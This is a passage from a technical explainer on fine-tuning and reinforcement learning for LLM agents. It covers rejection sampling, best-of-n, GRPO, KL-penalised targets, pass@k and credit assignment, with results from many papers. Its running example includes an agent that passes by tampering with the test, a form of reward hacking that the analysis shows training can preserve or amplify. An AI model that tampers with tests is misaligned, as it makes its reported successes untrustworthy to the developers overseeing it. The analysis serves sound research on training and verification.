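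Of the teacher's trajectories that pass the same tests, 96% read and fix, 3.9% fix after a blind edit and 0.1% tamper. Even without a filter, the teacher repairs the bug in 89% of attempts, a higher share than in the base model's filtered target. The choice of sampler therefore matters as much as the filter. *Terminal-Universe* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt working environments from recorded trajectories, had a strong teacher attempt tasks in them and kept the attempts that passed. Training on these attempts worked far better than imitating the original recordings, although both the sampler and the filter differed between the two.

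A model's own filtered target has the advantage of being closer to the base model than the teacher's filtered target is. Its forward KL to the base model is $\ln(1/0.4)$, or 0.92, compared with 1.46 for the teacher's.

Rejection sampling can waste many attempts, because a developer needs $1/Z$ on average for each one that passes, or a hundred at a pass rate of 1%. Kruszewski and colleagues add that a fixed pool of kept samples can lead to overfitting. Sampling again from the improved model yields more passes per attempt, but in the bug-fixing example a second round wouldn't change the target. Every trajectory would already pass, so the filter would remove nothing and tampering would stay at 25%.

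### Choosing among the passes

The formula above applies to one task. When a developer pools the passes from many tasks, each task's share of the data grows with its pass rate. On average, ten attempts at a task with a 90% pass rate yield nine passing trajectories, while ten attempts at a task with a 10% pass rate yield one.

Keeping one passing attempt per task reduces this imbalance. With ten attempts, the hard task contributes a trajectory with probability $1-0.9^{10}$, or 65%, and the easy one almost always does. *ZGCM-1* (2026) kept at most two trajectories per task environment from each of its two data sources. *SWE-Master* (2026) dropped tasks that the sampling model always or never solved. *EvoCUA* (2026), which trained agents to operate a computer, set the number of attempts at each task according to how well the agent already did on it.

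When the verifier gives a graded score, developers often use best-of-$n$ selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ attempts at each task. If no two scores are equal and $F(\tau)$ is the fraction of the model's attempts that score below $\tau$, the target becomes

$$p_n(\tau) = n\,F(\tau)^{n-1}\,p_0(\tau)$$

Best-of-$n$ sampling can raise a trajectory's probability by at most a factor of $n$. With four attempts, the target distribution gives a median trajectory half its original probability and the best trajectory almost four times its original probability. If the verifier only returns pass or fail and ties are broken at random, best-of-$n$ changes the weight of each task but not the relative probabilities of the passing trajectories within it. Lambert contrasts selecting the best answer to each prompt with taking the highest scores from the whole pool. In his example with five prompts,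 choosing the five best answers overall takes two from one prompt and none from another.

A developer can also choose among passing trajectories based on how the agent worked. Suppose that in the bug-fixing example the developer collects passing trajectories in groups of four and keeps one from each group, choosing one in which the agent read the file if there is one. Half of the passing trajectories begin with reading, so the chance that none of the four does is 1/16. In the resulting target, the agent reads the file and fixes the bug in 94% of trajectories and tampers in 3%. This works without better tests because, in this example, the agent never tampers after reading the file.

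Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *EvolveSearch*, use a rule of this kind for web search. A 7-billion-parameter model makes 16 attempts at each question during RL, and three rules choose what to keep:

- The reward must be at least 0.7. The reward is 0.5 for correct format and another 0.5 for a correct answer, so only correct answers in the right format qualify.
- For each question, the attempt with the most tool calls survives.
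- From the current and earlier rounds together, the 2,000 attempts with the most tool calls go into the training set.

The developers then fine-tune the original model on this set and start the next round of RL from the fine-tuned model. The fine-tuning favours correct answers that took many searches, and the trained models did search more with each round. After three rounds, accuracy on the four question sets used in training averaged 76.2%, compared with 73.8% for the same amount of RL without the fine-tuning rounds. On three other question sets, accuracy averaged 53.7% with the fine-tuning rounds and 53.2% without them.

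Dropping any of the three rules lowered the scores. But the scores were measured after further RL, so they show how good a starting point for RL the selected data provide. Preferring trajectories with many tool calls also favors redundant searches as much as necessary ones, and most of the test questions took the model only three searches.

### Lucky successes

So far, each action in the example has had a fixed result, but many real tools are less predictable. A web page may fail to load, a test may pass only on some runs, and a simulated customer may react differently to the same message. An agent that guesses what is in a file it hasn't opened also can't be sure the guess is right.

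The filter then selects for favourable replies as well as good actions, and the model can only learn the actions. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, gives the policy that imitation of successes aims at:

$$\pi_+(a\mid h) = \pi_0(a\mid h)\,\frac{Q(h,a)}{V(h)}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the sampling policy, $Q(h,a)$ is its chance of success after taking action $a$ at history $h$, and $V(h)$ is its average chance of success from that history. An action that succeeds twice as often as the average becomes twice as likely.

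Suppose an agent tries two actions equally often, and chance decides the result. Action A succeeds 60% of the time and action B 20%, so the agent succeeds in 40% of attempts. Of every 100 attempts, 30 are successes with A and 10 are successes with B. A model that imitates the 40 successes chooses A 75% of the time, and it succeeds in

$$0.75\times 0.6 + 0.25\times 0.2 = 50\%$$

of attempts, although every trajectory it trained on had succeeded. Russo explains that imitation "cannot re-create the luck". More data wouldn't help, because the calculation already assumes an unlimited supply.

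Repeating the procedure helps because each round multiplies the odds of choosing A over B by three, the ratio of their success rates. After the second round the model chooses A 90% of the time and succeeds in 56% of attempts, and after the third it chooses A 96% of the time and succeeds in 58.6%. The success rate approaches 60%, the most any policy can achieve here.

Russo proves that the gain depends on how much the choice of action affects success. In a one-step problem, the relative improvement equals the squared ratio of the standard deviation of the success rates to their mean. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.2 and the mean is 0.4, so the average success rate rises by $(0.2/0.4)^2$, or a quarter, from 40% to 50%. If the two actions instead succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, one round of imitation closes only 1% of the gap to always choosing the better one. Rare actions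 also gain probability slowly, because $Q$ can't exceed 1 and so no action's probability can grow by more than a factor of $1/V$ in one round. When the average success rate is 40%, an action with a probability of 1% reaches at most 2.5%.

Imitating successes never lowers the success rate if the model fits them exactly. Fine-tuning never achieves an exact fit, but Russo bounds the resulting drop in success rate. In a deterministic environment, a model whose loss per trajectory exceeds the minimum by $\Delta$ has a success rate within $\sqrt{\Delta/2}$ of what an exact fit would give, so an excess of 0.02 could lower the success rate by up to 10 percentage points. Whether repeated rounds always converge on a good policy is an open problem. The procedure doesn't force the model to explore, and the model stops improving if it settles on one way of acting too early.

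The guarantee also requires that the filter measure what the developer cares about. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) describes an agent with a safe option that always pays 1 and a gamble that often pays 1 but loses 2.5 on average. Of the trajectories that earn exactly 1, a third contain the gamble. An agent trained to imitate all of these trajectories also gambles a third of the time, so it earns −0.17 on average instead of 1. A filter on passing tests can likewise keep trajectories with a command that usually works but occasionally deletes a user's files.

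Raising the threshold for keeping a result can make this worse. Russo simulates a choice among 100 options and keeps only results above a threshold. Moderately high thresholds speed up learning, but very high ones favour options with erratic results over a reliably good one, and average performance falls. Paster and colleagues avoid the problem by grouping trajectories so that luck doesn't determine the group, and selecting by each group's average result. A developer of coding agents could do something similar by running the same solution several times before accepting it.

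In *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022) find that labeling each trajectory with whatever outcome it happened to reach, then training on all of them, doesn't necessarily improve a policy. This doesn't contradict Russo's guarantee, which covers a single fixed definition of success, the usual case when a developer filters agent trajectories with tests.

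### Mistakes inside kept trajectories

Rejection sampling assigns credit to whole trajectories, so a mistake in a kept trajectory gets the same weight as its repair. If an agent edits the wrong file, notices the failing test, undoes the edit and fixes the bug, the fine-tuned model learns the wrong edit along with the recovery. Such trajectories can be common. In the part of the *Terminal-Universe* data where a simulated user makes several requests in a row, 69.6% of the 3,079 sessions that Wu and colleagues kept contain a failure that the agent later repaired.

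Rejected trajectories contribute no gradient. They become less likely only because the accepted ones become more likely, and the model gets no information about which action caused the failure. If every attempt at a task fails, the task drops out of training. *FailForge* (2026) notes that most training pipelines for coding agents discard failures this way, and it builds extra training data from those tasks.

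*Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi et al., 2026) filters individual turns rather than whole trajectories. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, read 5,000 failed trajectories and marked the turns that set the agent back. During training, the marked turns stay in the history but don't count toward the loss. The student can therefore learn how the teacher recovered from an error without learning to make it.

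They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on trajectories from a stronger one and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues:

| Training trajectories | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| None | 7.0% |
| 5,000 failed | 28.5% |
| 5,000 failed, harmful turns masked | 29.7% |
| 5,000 passed and 5,000 failed | 28.5% |
| 5,000 passed | 30.9% |
| 5,000 passed and 5,000 failed, harmful turns masked in the failed ones | 32.2% |
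| 5,000 passed and 5,000 failed, harmful turns masked in both | 29.4% |

Ordinary rejection sampling scored 2.4 points higher than training on all trajectories, and masking only the harmful turns of failed trajectories scored 3.7 points higher. The 1.3-point difference between the two methods (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.3) is small, since two training runs that differed only in their random seed were 1.1 points apart on average. With seven attempts at each issue, the models trained with either method resolved 45.8% of issues.

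Most of the improvement came from imitating the teacher. Training on failed trajectories alone raised the student from 7.0% to 28.5%, presumably because most of what the teacher did in them was sound. The marking model labelled 7.1% of the turns in failed trajectories as harmful, and 4.1% of those in successful ones. On 444 turns that Slinko and colleagues labelled by hand, it found only 28% of the harmful ones, and 60% of the turns it flagged were harmful. These errors may explain why masking turns in successful trajectories lowered the result, since wrongly masking a turn there removes an action that was part of a working solution.

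### When discarding failures helps

Experiments have given conflicting results on whether discarding a teacher's failed trajectories helps. In *AgentTuning* (2023), which used GPT-4 as a teacher, filtering raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 1.34 to 1.96 on the kinds of task it had trained on and from 0.47 to 0.65 on others. *SERA* (2026) compared equal-sized training sets of strictly verified, loosely verified and unverified trajectories, and found that they gave similar results on SWE-bench Verified.

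Other results favour keeping the failed trajectories. Pi, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, report 12.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 without filtering and 5.06% with successful trajectories only. The unfiltered set was about three times as large, which could account for much of the gap. *Terminal-World* (2026) tried to separate the effect of filtering from that of dataset size, and found that removing the failed trajectories did more harm than shrinking the dataset. It suggests that the failures cover harder tasks and contain more examples of correcting an error. Training the model to avoid the failed trajectories, by reversing the sign of their loss, gave even worse results. This would make sense if most turns in a failed trajectory are useful, because the reversed loss lowers the probability of all of them.

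The survey *Terminal Agents* (2026) warns that keeping only successful trajectories can remove the failed installations and dead ends that would teach an agent to diagnose problems. A strong teacher's failed trajectories can also be worth imitating because they still contain better actions than the student would choose.

That argument doesn't apply when the model trains on its own trajectories. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) fine-tuned the GLM-4.6 model on its own long trajectories from 1,181 queries. The model's average score on five benchmarks was 0.405 before training, 0.421 after training on filtered trajectories and 0.205 after training on unfiltered ones. A model that imitates itself should in theory perform about as well as before, so the steep fall probably has a further cause, such as overfitting to a small dataset or a mismatch between the training tasks and the benchmarks.

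Filtering trajectories only by success or failure also ignores how the agent behaved. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) trained a model to run the post-training of other models, and filtered its trajectories by result, by behaviour or by both. The overall score was 26.13 with the result filter alone, 30.66 with the behaviour filter alone and 53.29 with both.

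## Reinforcement learning with pass/fail rewards

Unlike rejection sampling, which gives failed attempts no weight, RL gives them a negative weight and keeps collecting new attempts as the model changes. In the simplest case, the reward is 1 if the verifier accepts the trajectory and 0 if it doesn't. Researchers often call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

### The tilted target

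A developer usually wants a higher pass rate without losing the rest of the base model's behaviour. One way to express this is to maximise the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model:

$$J(q) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim q}\big[r(\tau)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_0)$$

Here $q$ is the trained model's distribution over trajectories, $p_0$ is the base model's, $r$ is the reward, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. The best possible $q$ is the tilted target, in which each trajectory's original probability is multiplied by the exponential of its reward divided by $\beta$:

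$$p_\beta(\tau) = \frac{p_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}}{Z_\beta}, \qquad Z_\beta = \sum_\tau p_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

To see why, write out the reverse KL from $q$ to this target:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\beta) = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_0) - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim q}\big[r(\tau)\big] + \log Z_\beta$$

Multiplying by $\beta$ and rearranging gives

$$J(q) = \beta\log Z_\beta - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\beta)$$

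The first term doesn't depend on $q$, so maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising the reverse KL to the tilted target. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as a Bayesian update, with the base model as the prior, the reward as the evidence and the tilted target as the posterior.

With a pass/fail reward, the tilt multiplies the probability of every passing trajectory by $e^{1/\beta}$, leaves the failures alone, and rescales so that everything adds up to 1. A base pass rate of $p$ becomes

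$$\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

In the bug-fixing example, where the base model passes 40% of the time, the pass rate rises to 83% at $\beta = 0.5$ and to 99.99% at $\beta = 0.1$:

| Trajectory | Base model | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads, then fixes the bug | 20% | 41.6% | 50.0% |
| Reads, then fails | 20% | 5.6% | below 0.01% |
| Edits blind, then fixes the bug | 10% | 20.8% | 25.0% |
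| Edits blind, then tampers with the test | 10% | 20.8% | 25.0% |
| Edits blind, then fails | 40% | 11.2% | below 0.01% |

Tampering grows by the same factor as the real repairs, because the reward can't tell them apart.

The same $\beta$ raises the pass rate by much less on a harder task. At $\beta = 0.5$, a pass rate of 1% rises only to 6.9%. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) points out that a target pass rate of 90% requires a $\beta$ of 0.23 if the base model passes 10% of the time, and 0.45 if it passes half the time. He therefore suggests that developers choose the pass rate they want and calculate $\beta$ from it.

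### When tools reply at random

The tools in the example have so far been deterministic, so a policy could produce any distribution over the five trajectories. If the tools' replies are partly random, tilting whole trajectories would also make lucky replies more common, which no policy can do. Take the earlier agent that chooses equally often between action A (60% success) and action B (20%). A tilt with $\beta = 0.5$ would again give a success rate of 83%, although always choosing A yields only 60%. In the tilted distribution, A would succeed 92% of the time. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) describes a case in which the tilt changes the outcomes even though the agent has only one action available.

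The best achievable policy leaves the replies as they are and tilts each action by its expected future value:

$$\pi^*(a\mid h) = \pi_0(a\mid h)\,e^{(Q(h,a)-V(h))/\beta}$$

$$Q(h,a) = \mathbb{E}_{o\sim P_{\text{env}}}\big[V(h')\big], \qquad V(h) = \beta\log\sum_a \pi_0(a\mid h)\,e^{Q(h,a)/\beta}$$

Here $h'$ is the history after the reply. At the end of the trajectory, $V$ equals the reward, and we compute earlier values by working backwards. These values include the penalties the model will incur later, so $Q$ is not quite the probability of success.

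In the two-action example there are no later choices, so the values are 0.6 and 0.2. With $\beta = 0.5$ the best policy chooses A 69% of the time and succeeds in 47.6% of attempts. With $\beta = 0.1$ it chooses A 98% of the time and succeeds in 59.3%. As $\beta$ falls further, it approaches always choosing A. A single round of imitating successes would produce a policy that chooses A only 75% of the time, so RL and rejection sampling have different targets here, even in the limit.

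*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) explains why the mistaken version, which tilts the environment's replies too, can be dangerous when rewards are graded. The mistaken version averages the exponentials of the possible rewards, so one very good outcome dominates. With $\beta = 0.1$, it values a gamble that gives a reward of 1 in 30% of cases and 0 otherwise at 0.88, above a safe action that always gives 0.5. Holding the environment fixed restores the gamble's true value of 0.3.

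### Why a model may collapse onto a few solutions

Many developers set $\beta$ to zero and maximise the pass rate alone. Dymetman shows that every distribution over passing trajectories then gets the same score. In the deterministic bug-fixing example, a model scores 1 if it always reads the file and fixes the bug, if it always tampers, or if it matches the filtered target, which mixes all three passing trajectories. The objective doesn't favour variety, so the details of training determine which of these the model learns.

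A KL penalty breaks the tie in favor of the filtered target, because it stays closest to the base model. At $\beta = 0.1$, the filtered target scores 0.91, compared with 0.84 for always reading and fixing and 0.77 for always tampering. The tilted target approaches the filtered one as $\beta$ falls, with the forward KL from the filtered target to the tilted one dropping from 0.185 at $\beta = 0.5$ to 0.00007 at $\beta = 0.1$.

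RL with a small $\beta$ can still lose some of the base model's range of solutions if the model can't reach the target exactly. Such a model has to trade pass rate against closeness to the base model, and a small $\beta$ gives pass rate far more weight. At $\beta = 0.01$, one extra percentage point of pass rate offsets one unit of KL, which in the bug-fixing example is more than the KL between the base model and its filtered target (0.92).

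The highest pass rate a limited model can reach often comes from repeating a few solutions. The model can repeat one passing trajectory just by making one token very likely at each step. Reproducing the filtered target is harder because the model has to keep many solutions in the right proportions and make each early choice fit the later ones.

Dymetman demonstrates this with sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three. A sequence passes if its first and last tokens match, so nine of the 27 possible sequences pass. The trained model chooses the last token based only on the middle one, so it can't use the first. At $\beta = 0.2$, the best policy that training found put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token. At $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy found put 97% on just one sequence.

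The same limited model could have stayed much closer to the filtered target. Minimising the forward KL instead kept more of the variety, but the model then passed only 39% of the time, barely more than the base model's 35%. Dymetman also tried a model that could represent the target exactly, and gradient training still collapsed when $\beta$ was small, so limited capacity isn't the only cause. He offers the account as a qualitative prediction for real language models and hasn't proved that they must collapse.

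Korbak and colleagues observe that if one text has the highest reward, a model that maximises reward alone should produce only that text, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. Better exploration or a better reward therefore wouldn't solve the problem.

### The policy gradient and GRPO

RL can't compute the sum over all trajectories, so it estimates the gradient of the pass rate from the model's own attempts:

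$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\theta}\big[r(\tau)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\theta}\big[(r(\tau)-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(\tau)\big]$$

The baseline $b$ is a constant that RL subtracts from the reward to reduce noise. The algorithm REINFORCE follows this formula directly. To include the KL penalty, the developer subtracts $\beta\log(p_\theta(\tau)/p_0(\tau))$ from the reward. PPO, another common algorithm, trains a second model to estimate the baseline.

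GRPO avoids the second model by comparing several attempts at the same task. With $G$ attempts and rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If two attempts out of five pass, the mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.4\times 0.6} \approx 0.49$. Each pass gets an advantage of $0.6/0.49 = +1.22$ and each failure gets $-0.4/0.49 = -0.82$. An attempt with the rarer result always gets an advantage of larger magnitude. If only one attempt passes, it gets +2 and each of the four failures gets −0.5. In the basic method, every token the model wrote in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage, though other methods divide it among turns.

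When all attempts at a task pass or all fail, every advantage is zero, so the task contributes nothing to the update. At a pass rate of 1%, this happens in 92% of groups of eight attempts.

Developers often make several updates from one batch of attempts. GRPO and PPO limit how far these can go by clipping. Let $\rho$ be a token's probability under the current model divided by its probability when the model generated it. The training objective for that token is

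$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big)$$

where the clip function keeps $\rho$ within the given limits. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token from a passing attempt that had a probability of 0.50 gets no further push once it reaches 0.60.

Clipping matters more for agents, whose attempts can last for minutes. Zhang explains that the machines running the attempts usually use an older copy of the model, so many ratios have already moved away from 1 before the update begins, and clipping them biases the result. Running a group of long attempts per task also takes a lot of compute. Zhang's alternative needs only one attempt per task and measures the KL penalty relative to the model version that generated the data.

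Updating the reference after each round lets the model move further from the original. Suppose the tools are deterministic and each round of training exactly reaches the tilted target for whole trajectories. Then five rounds at $\beta = 0.5$, each using the previous round's result as its reference, have the same effect as a single round at $\beta = 0.1$.

### How much each task counts

With many tasks, the choice of weights also decides which tasks drive the training. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, work out what each method climbs on a task with pass rate $p$:

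- The plain policy gradient climbs $p$ itself.
- Filtering on fresh samples climbs $\log p$, provided that the developer keeps sampling until each task has the same number of passes.
- GRPO climbs $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ in the idealised case of very large groups.

Differentiating shows how strongly each method weights the gradient of a task's pass rate. The weights are 1, $1/p$ and $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$:

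| Pass rate | Plain policy gradient | Balanced filtering | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 100 | about 10 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 99% | 1 | about 1 | about 10 |

GRPO therefore gives extra weight both to tasks the model almost always solves and to tasks it almost never solves. These weights multiply a gradient that is small at both extremes. If a single parameter, the log-odds of passing, determines the pass rate $p$ on a task, the plain policy gradient for that parameter is $p(1-p)$. At a pass rate of 1%, the gradient is 0.01 for plain policy gradient, 0.10 for GRPO and 0.99 for balanced filtering.

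The differences shrink with realistic numbers of attempts. If a developer makes eight attempts at each task, averages over the passes and skips tasks without any, the formulas of Davis and Recht give filtering a weight of about 7.7 and GRPO about 2.6 at a pass rate of 1%. At that rate, most groups of eight attempts contain no pass, and no formula can extract a signal from them. If the developer gives every fresh pass the same weight and doesn't balance the tasks, filtering becomes the plain policy gradient.

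On a single task, all three objectives have the same maximum, since each rises whenever $p$ rises. A sufficiently flexible model could also maximise all three across many tasks by passing every task. Davis and Recht therefore see no reason to prefer either of the others to the plain pass rate. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues for the $\log p$ objective when a developer can run only a fixed total number of attempts. It uses that objective to derive the least noisy gradient estimate within the limit, and uses estimated pass rates to decide how many attempts each task should get.

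*Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compared GRPO with rejection sampling on a synthetic counting task, using a 4-billion-parameter model and the same prompts and verifier for both. GRPO scored 8.4 points higher on easy prompts, 9.2 on a mixed set and 10.9 on a curated set. On the curated set, repeating the rejection sampling for three rounds narrowed the gap by 3.2 points, so fresher samples explain some of GRPO's advantage but probably not most of it. GRPO also learns from failures, but the comparison doesn't isolate that effect. The study used one task family and three runs per condition, so the size of the gap may not carry over to other settings.

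### An experiment with theorem proving

Kruszewski and colleagues tested whether a different measure of distance would keep more of the base model's solutions. They aimed at the filtered target $p^*$ and used α-divergences, a family of measures that runs from the forward KL at $\alpha = 0$ to the reverse KL at $\alpha = 1$. The model learns from its own attempts, and each attempt gets the score

$$\min\!\left(\left(\frac{p^*(\tau)}{p_\theta(\tau)}\right)^{1-\alpha} - 1,\; 10\right)$$

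from which they subtract the average score of the other attempts at the same problem. A failed attempt always scores −1, because the filtered target gives it no probability. The score of a pass depends on whether the model already produces it too often. At $\alpha = 0.25$, a proof that is four times as likely under the target as under the current model scores +1.83, and a proof that is only a quarter as likely scores −0.65. At $\alpha = 0.999$, both score almost exactly zero, so only the difference between passing and failing matters and the method behaves like the plain policy gradient.

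The experiments started with a 7-billion-parameter model that had already gone through SFT on proofs in Lean, a language in which software checks every step. Of about 10,000 problems known to be solvable, 200 were held out for testing. Training ran for 200 steps, with 512 attempts per step. The evaluation compared pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, with pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts does. The GRPO runs left out the division by the standard deviation and, unless stated otherwise, the KL penalty.

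GRPO had a much higher pass@1 than the base model, but the base model overtook it at about 16 attempts. The version with $\alpha = 0.25$ had a pass@1 between the base model's and GRPO's, and the highest pass@256 of all the methods. Values of $\alpha$ close to 1 matched the RL methods at pass@1 and usually kept more coverage. GRPO with a strong KL penalty ($\beta = 0.1$) also preserved coverage, but the penalty somewhat lowered pass@1.

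The changes on individual problems explain the crossing curves. GRPO and the version with $\alpha = 0.999$ made many medium-difficulty problems easy, but the trained models failed in all 256 attempts on other problems that the base model had sometimes solved. With $\alpha = 0.25$, fewer problems became easy, and only three became unsolvable in 256 attempts. On one problem examined closely, the GRPO-trained model wrote the same proof in all 16 attempts.

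The experiment supports the theory, since changing the divergence while keeping the same target changed how much variety the model kept. Kruszewski and colleagues leave open whether limited capacity or the course of training causes the loss of variety. The experiment also covers only one model, which wrote complete proofs without tool calls.

### Does RL teach anything new?

For a task with pass rate $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ independent attempts is

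$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

RL can improve a model's pass@1 while making its pass@256 worse. Suppose a base model passes one task 40% of the time and another 2% of the time, and RL changes these rates to 95% and 0.1%. Average pass@1 rises from 21% to 48%, while average pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 61%.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in maths, programming and visual reasoning. RL-trained models were ahead at small $k$, but their base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva maths set, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its RL-trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Six RL algorithms gave similar results.

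Yue and colleagues read the solutions to 25 of the hardest maths problems that one base model had solved, and found at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of them, so the right answers weren't just guesses. Sampling more randomly from the RL-trained model helped only a little. Adding a KL penalty of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse, unlike the much stronger penalty in the Lean experiment. Distillation from a stronger model, however, raised the whole pass@k curve above the base model's.

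A smaller test gave a similar result. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level maths problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model answered correctly only after RL. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. Short RL training mostly taught the model to format its answers, although longer training also modestly improved its reasoning.

Much of the accuracy gain from RL can come from changing a small number of tokens. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) let a 4-billion-parameter base model write solutions to 120 competition problems, and replaced its next token only where the RL-trained version preferred a different one. They replaced about 4% of the tokens, and pass@1 rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, compared with 19.3% for the RL-trained model. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the RL-trained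 model does, was enough to raise pass@1 to 13.2%. At 256 attempts per problem, the base model with replaced tokens solved 67.5% of the problems and the RL-trained model solved 61.4%, so most of the improvement in pass@1 didn't depend on the RL-trained model's loss of variety. This method runs both models at every token, so it is useful for diagnosis but doesn't save compute.

The loss of coverage varies across tasks. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) sorts problems by how well the base model does on them. Problems that the base model never solves have no coverage to lose. The problems at risk are those it solves only once in many attempts, which are also the ones where repeated attempts are most useful.

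These studies don't establish a limit for frontier systems, because their models have between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters and most had a few hundred steps of RL on a narrow set of tasks. Yue and colleagues suggest that larger-scale training and interaction over many turns might overcome the limit they observed.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested the second of these with a 7-billion-parameter agent that could search a small set of documents. The hardest of its three question sets had 100 questions in which the second search depends on the result of the first, such as finding the nationality of a film's director. With 64 attempts per question, the base model solved 77, the RL-trained model 81, and a model trained with SFT on the same training questions 73. With one attempt, the RL-trained model was slightly behind the base model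 (33.5% against 36.3%), but it pulled ahead as the number of attempts grew, the reverse of the pattern in maths.

The RL-trained model's lead over the base model is too small to establish that RL widened the range of questions the agent can solve. The two models' results differed on six questions, and the RL-trained model solved five of them. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time. The evidence that the RL-trained model outperforms the SFT model is stronger. Their results differed on ten questions, and the RL-trained model solved nine of them. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. The SFT model also searched in much less varied ways than the other two, averaging 15 different sequences of searches per question, compared with 40 for the base model and 46 for the RL-trained model.

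Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL gave more probability to strategies the base model already had, which is close to how Yue and colleagues explain their results. The disagreement is partly about what counts as new. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so whether a solution counts as absent from the base model depends on how many attempts a researcher is willing to sample.

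*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL can make solutions that were practically out of reach common by improving their individual steps. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the base model gets each one right half of the time. It then solves the problem about once in a thousand attempts, and has a 22% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If RL on easier problems raises the success rate of each step to 90%, the model solves the hard problem in 35% of attempts, even if it never earned a reward on that problem during training.

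The order of tasks can therefore matter. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) notes that ordinary RL gets no signal from problems the model never solves, which most need a new approach. It proposes a curriculum to help the model learn to solve them.

The results of RL also depend on what the model learned beforehand. *Select and Improve* (2026) fine-tuned models on solutions that used forward reasoning, backward reasoning or a mixture of the two, then trained them with RL on problems that needed more steps. The models fine-tuned on only one strategy stopped improving at about 60% accuracy (forward) and 50% (backward), because each improved only on the type of problem that suited its strategy. The model fine-tuned on both learned during RL which strategy to use for which problem, and got better at using both.

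## Dividing credit among turns and tokens in reinforcement learning

Basic GRPO gives every turn in an attempt the same advantage, which depends only on how the whole attempt ended. Credit assignment means working out how much each turn, or each token, contributed to that result. The bug-fixing example is small enough that we can calculate the correct credit exactly and compare it with what GRPO assigns.

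### One score for the whole attempt

If the baseline is the base model's 40% pass rate and we skip GRPO's division by the standard deviation, every turn in a passing attempt gets an advantage of +0.6 and every turn in a failing attempt gets −0.4.

The true advantage of a turn is how much it changes the chance of passing. Attempts that begin by reading the file pass 50% of the time, so reading has an advantage of 0.5 − 0.4 = +0.1. Attempts that begin with a blind edit pass a third of the time, so a blind edit has an advantage of about −0.067. The second turn determines the result, so its advantage is the result (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure) minus the chance of passing just before it.

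| Trajectory | One score for both turns | True advantage, first turn | True advantage, second turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads, then fixes the bug | +0.6 | +0.1 | +0.5 |
| Reads, then fails | −0.4 | +0.1 | −0.5 |
| Edits blind, then fixes the bug | +0.6 | −0.067 | +0.667 |
| Edits blind, then tampers with the test | +0.6 | −0.067 | +0.667 |
| Edits blind, then fails | −0.4 | −0.067 | −0.333 |

The true advantages of the two turns add up to the score for the whole attempt. Tampering earns as much credit as a real repair after a blind edit, because better credit assignment can't correct a mistake in the tests.

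The single score is often wrong for a particular attempt but right on average. Reading gets +0.6 half the time and −0.4 otherwise, for an average of +0.1. A blind edit gets +0.6 a third of the time and −0.4 otherwise, for an average of −0.067. With enough attempts, both ways of scoring push the model in the same direction.

The single score and the true advantages give the same expected push on the log-odds of reading, 0.04, but the single score is much noisier. The standard deviation of the push from one attempt is 0.24 with the single score and 0.016 with the true advantages. With the single score, it takes 36 attempts for the random error in the average push to shrink to the size of the push itself. Reaching any given precision takes 216 times as many attempts with the single score as with the true advantages. A real developer can't gain that much from using advantages, because nobody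 knows the true ones in advance and estimating them takes compute.

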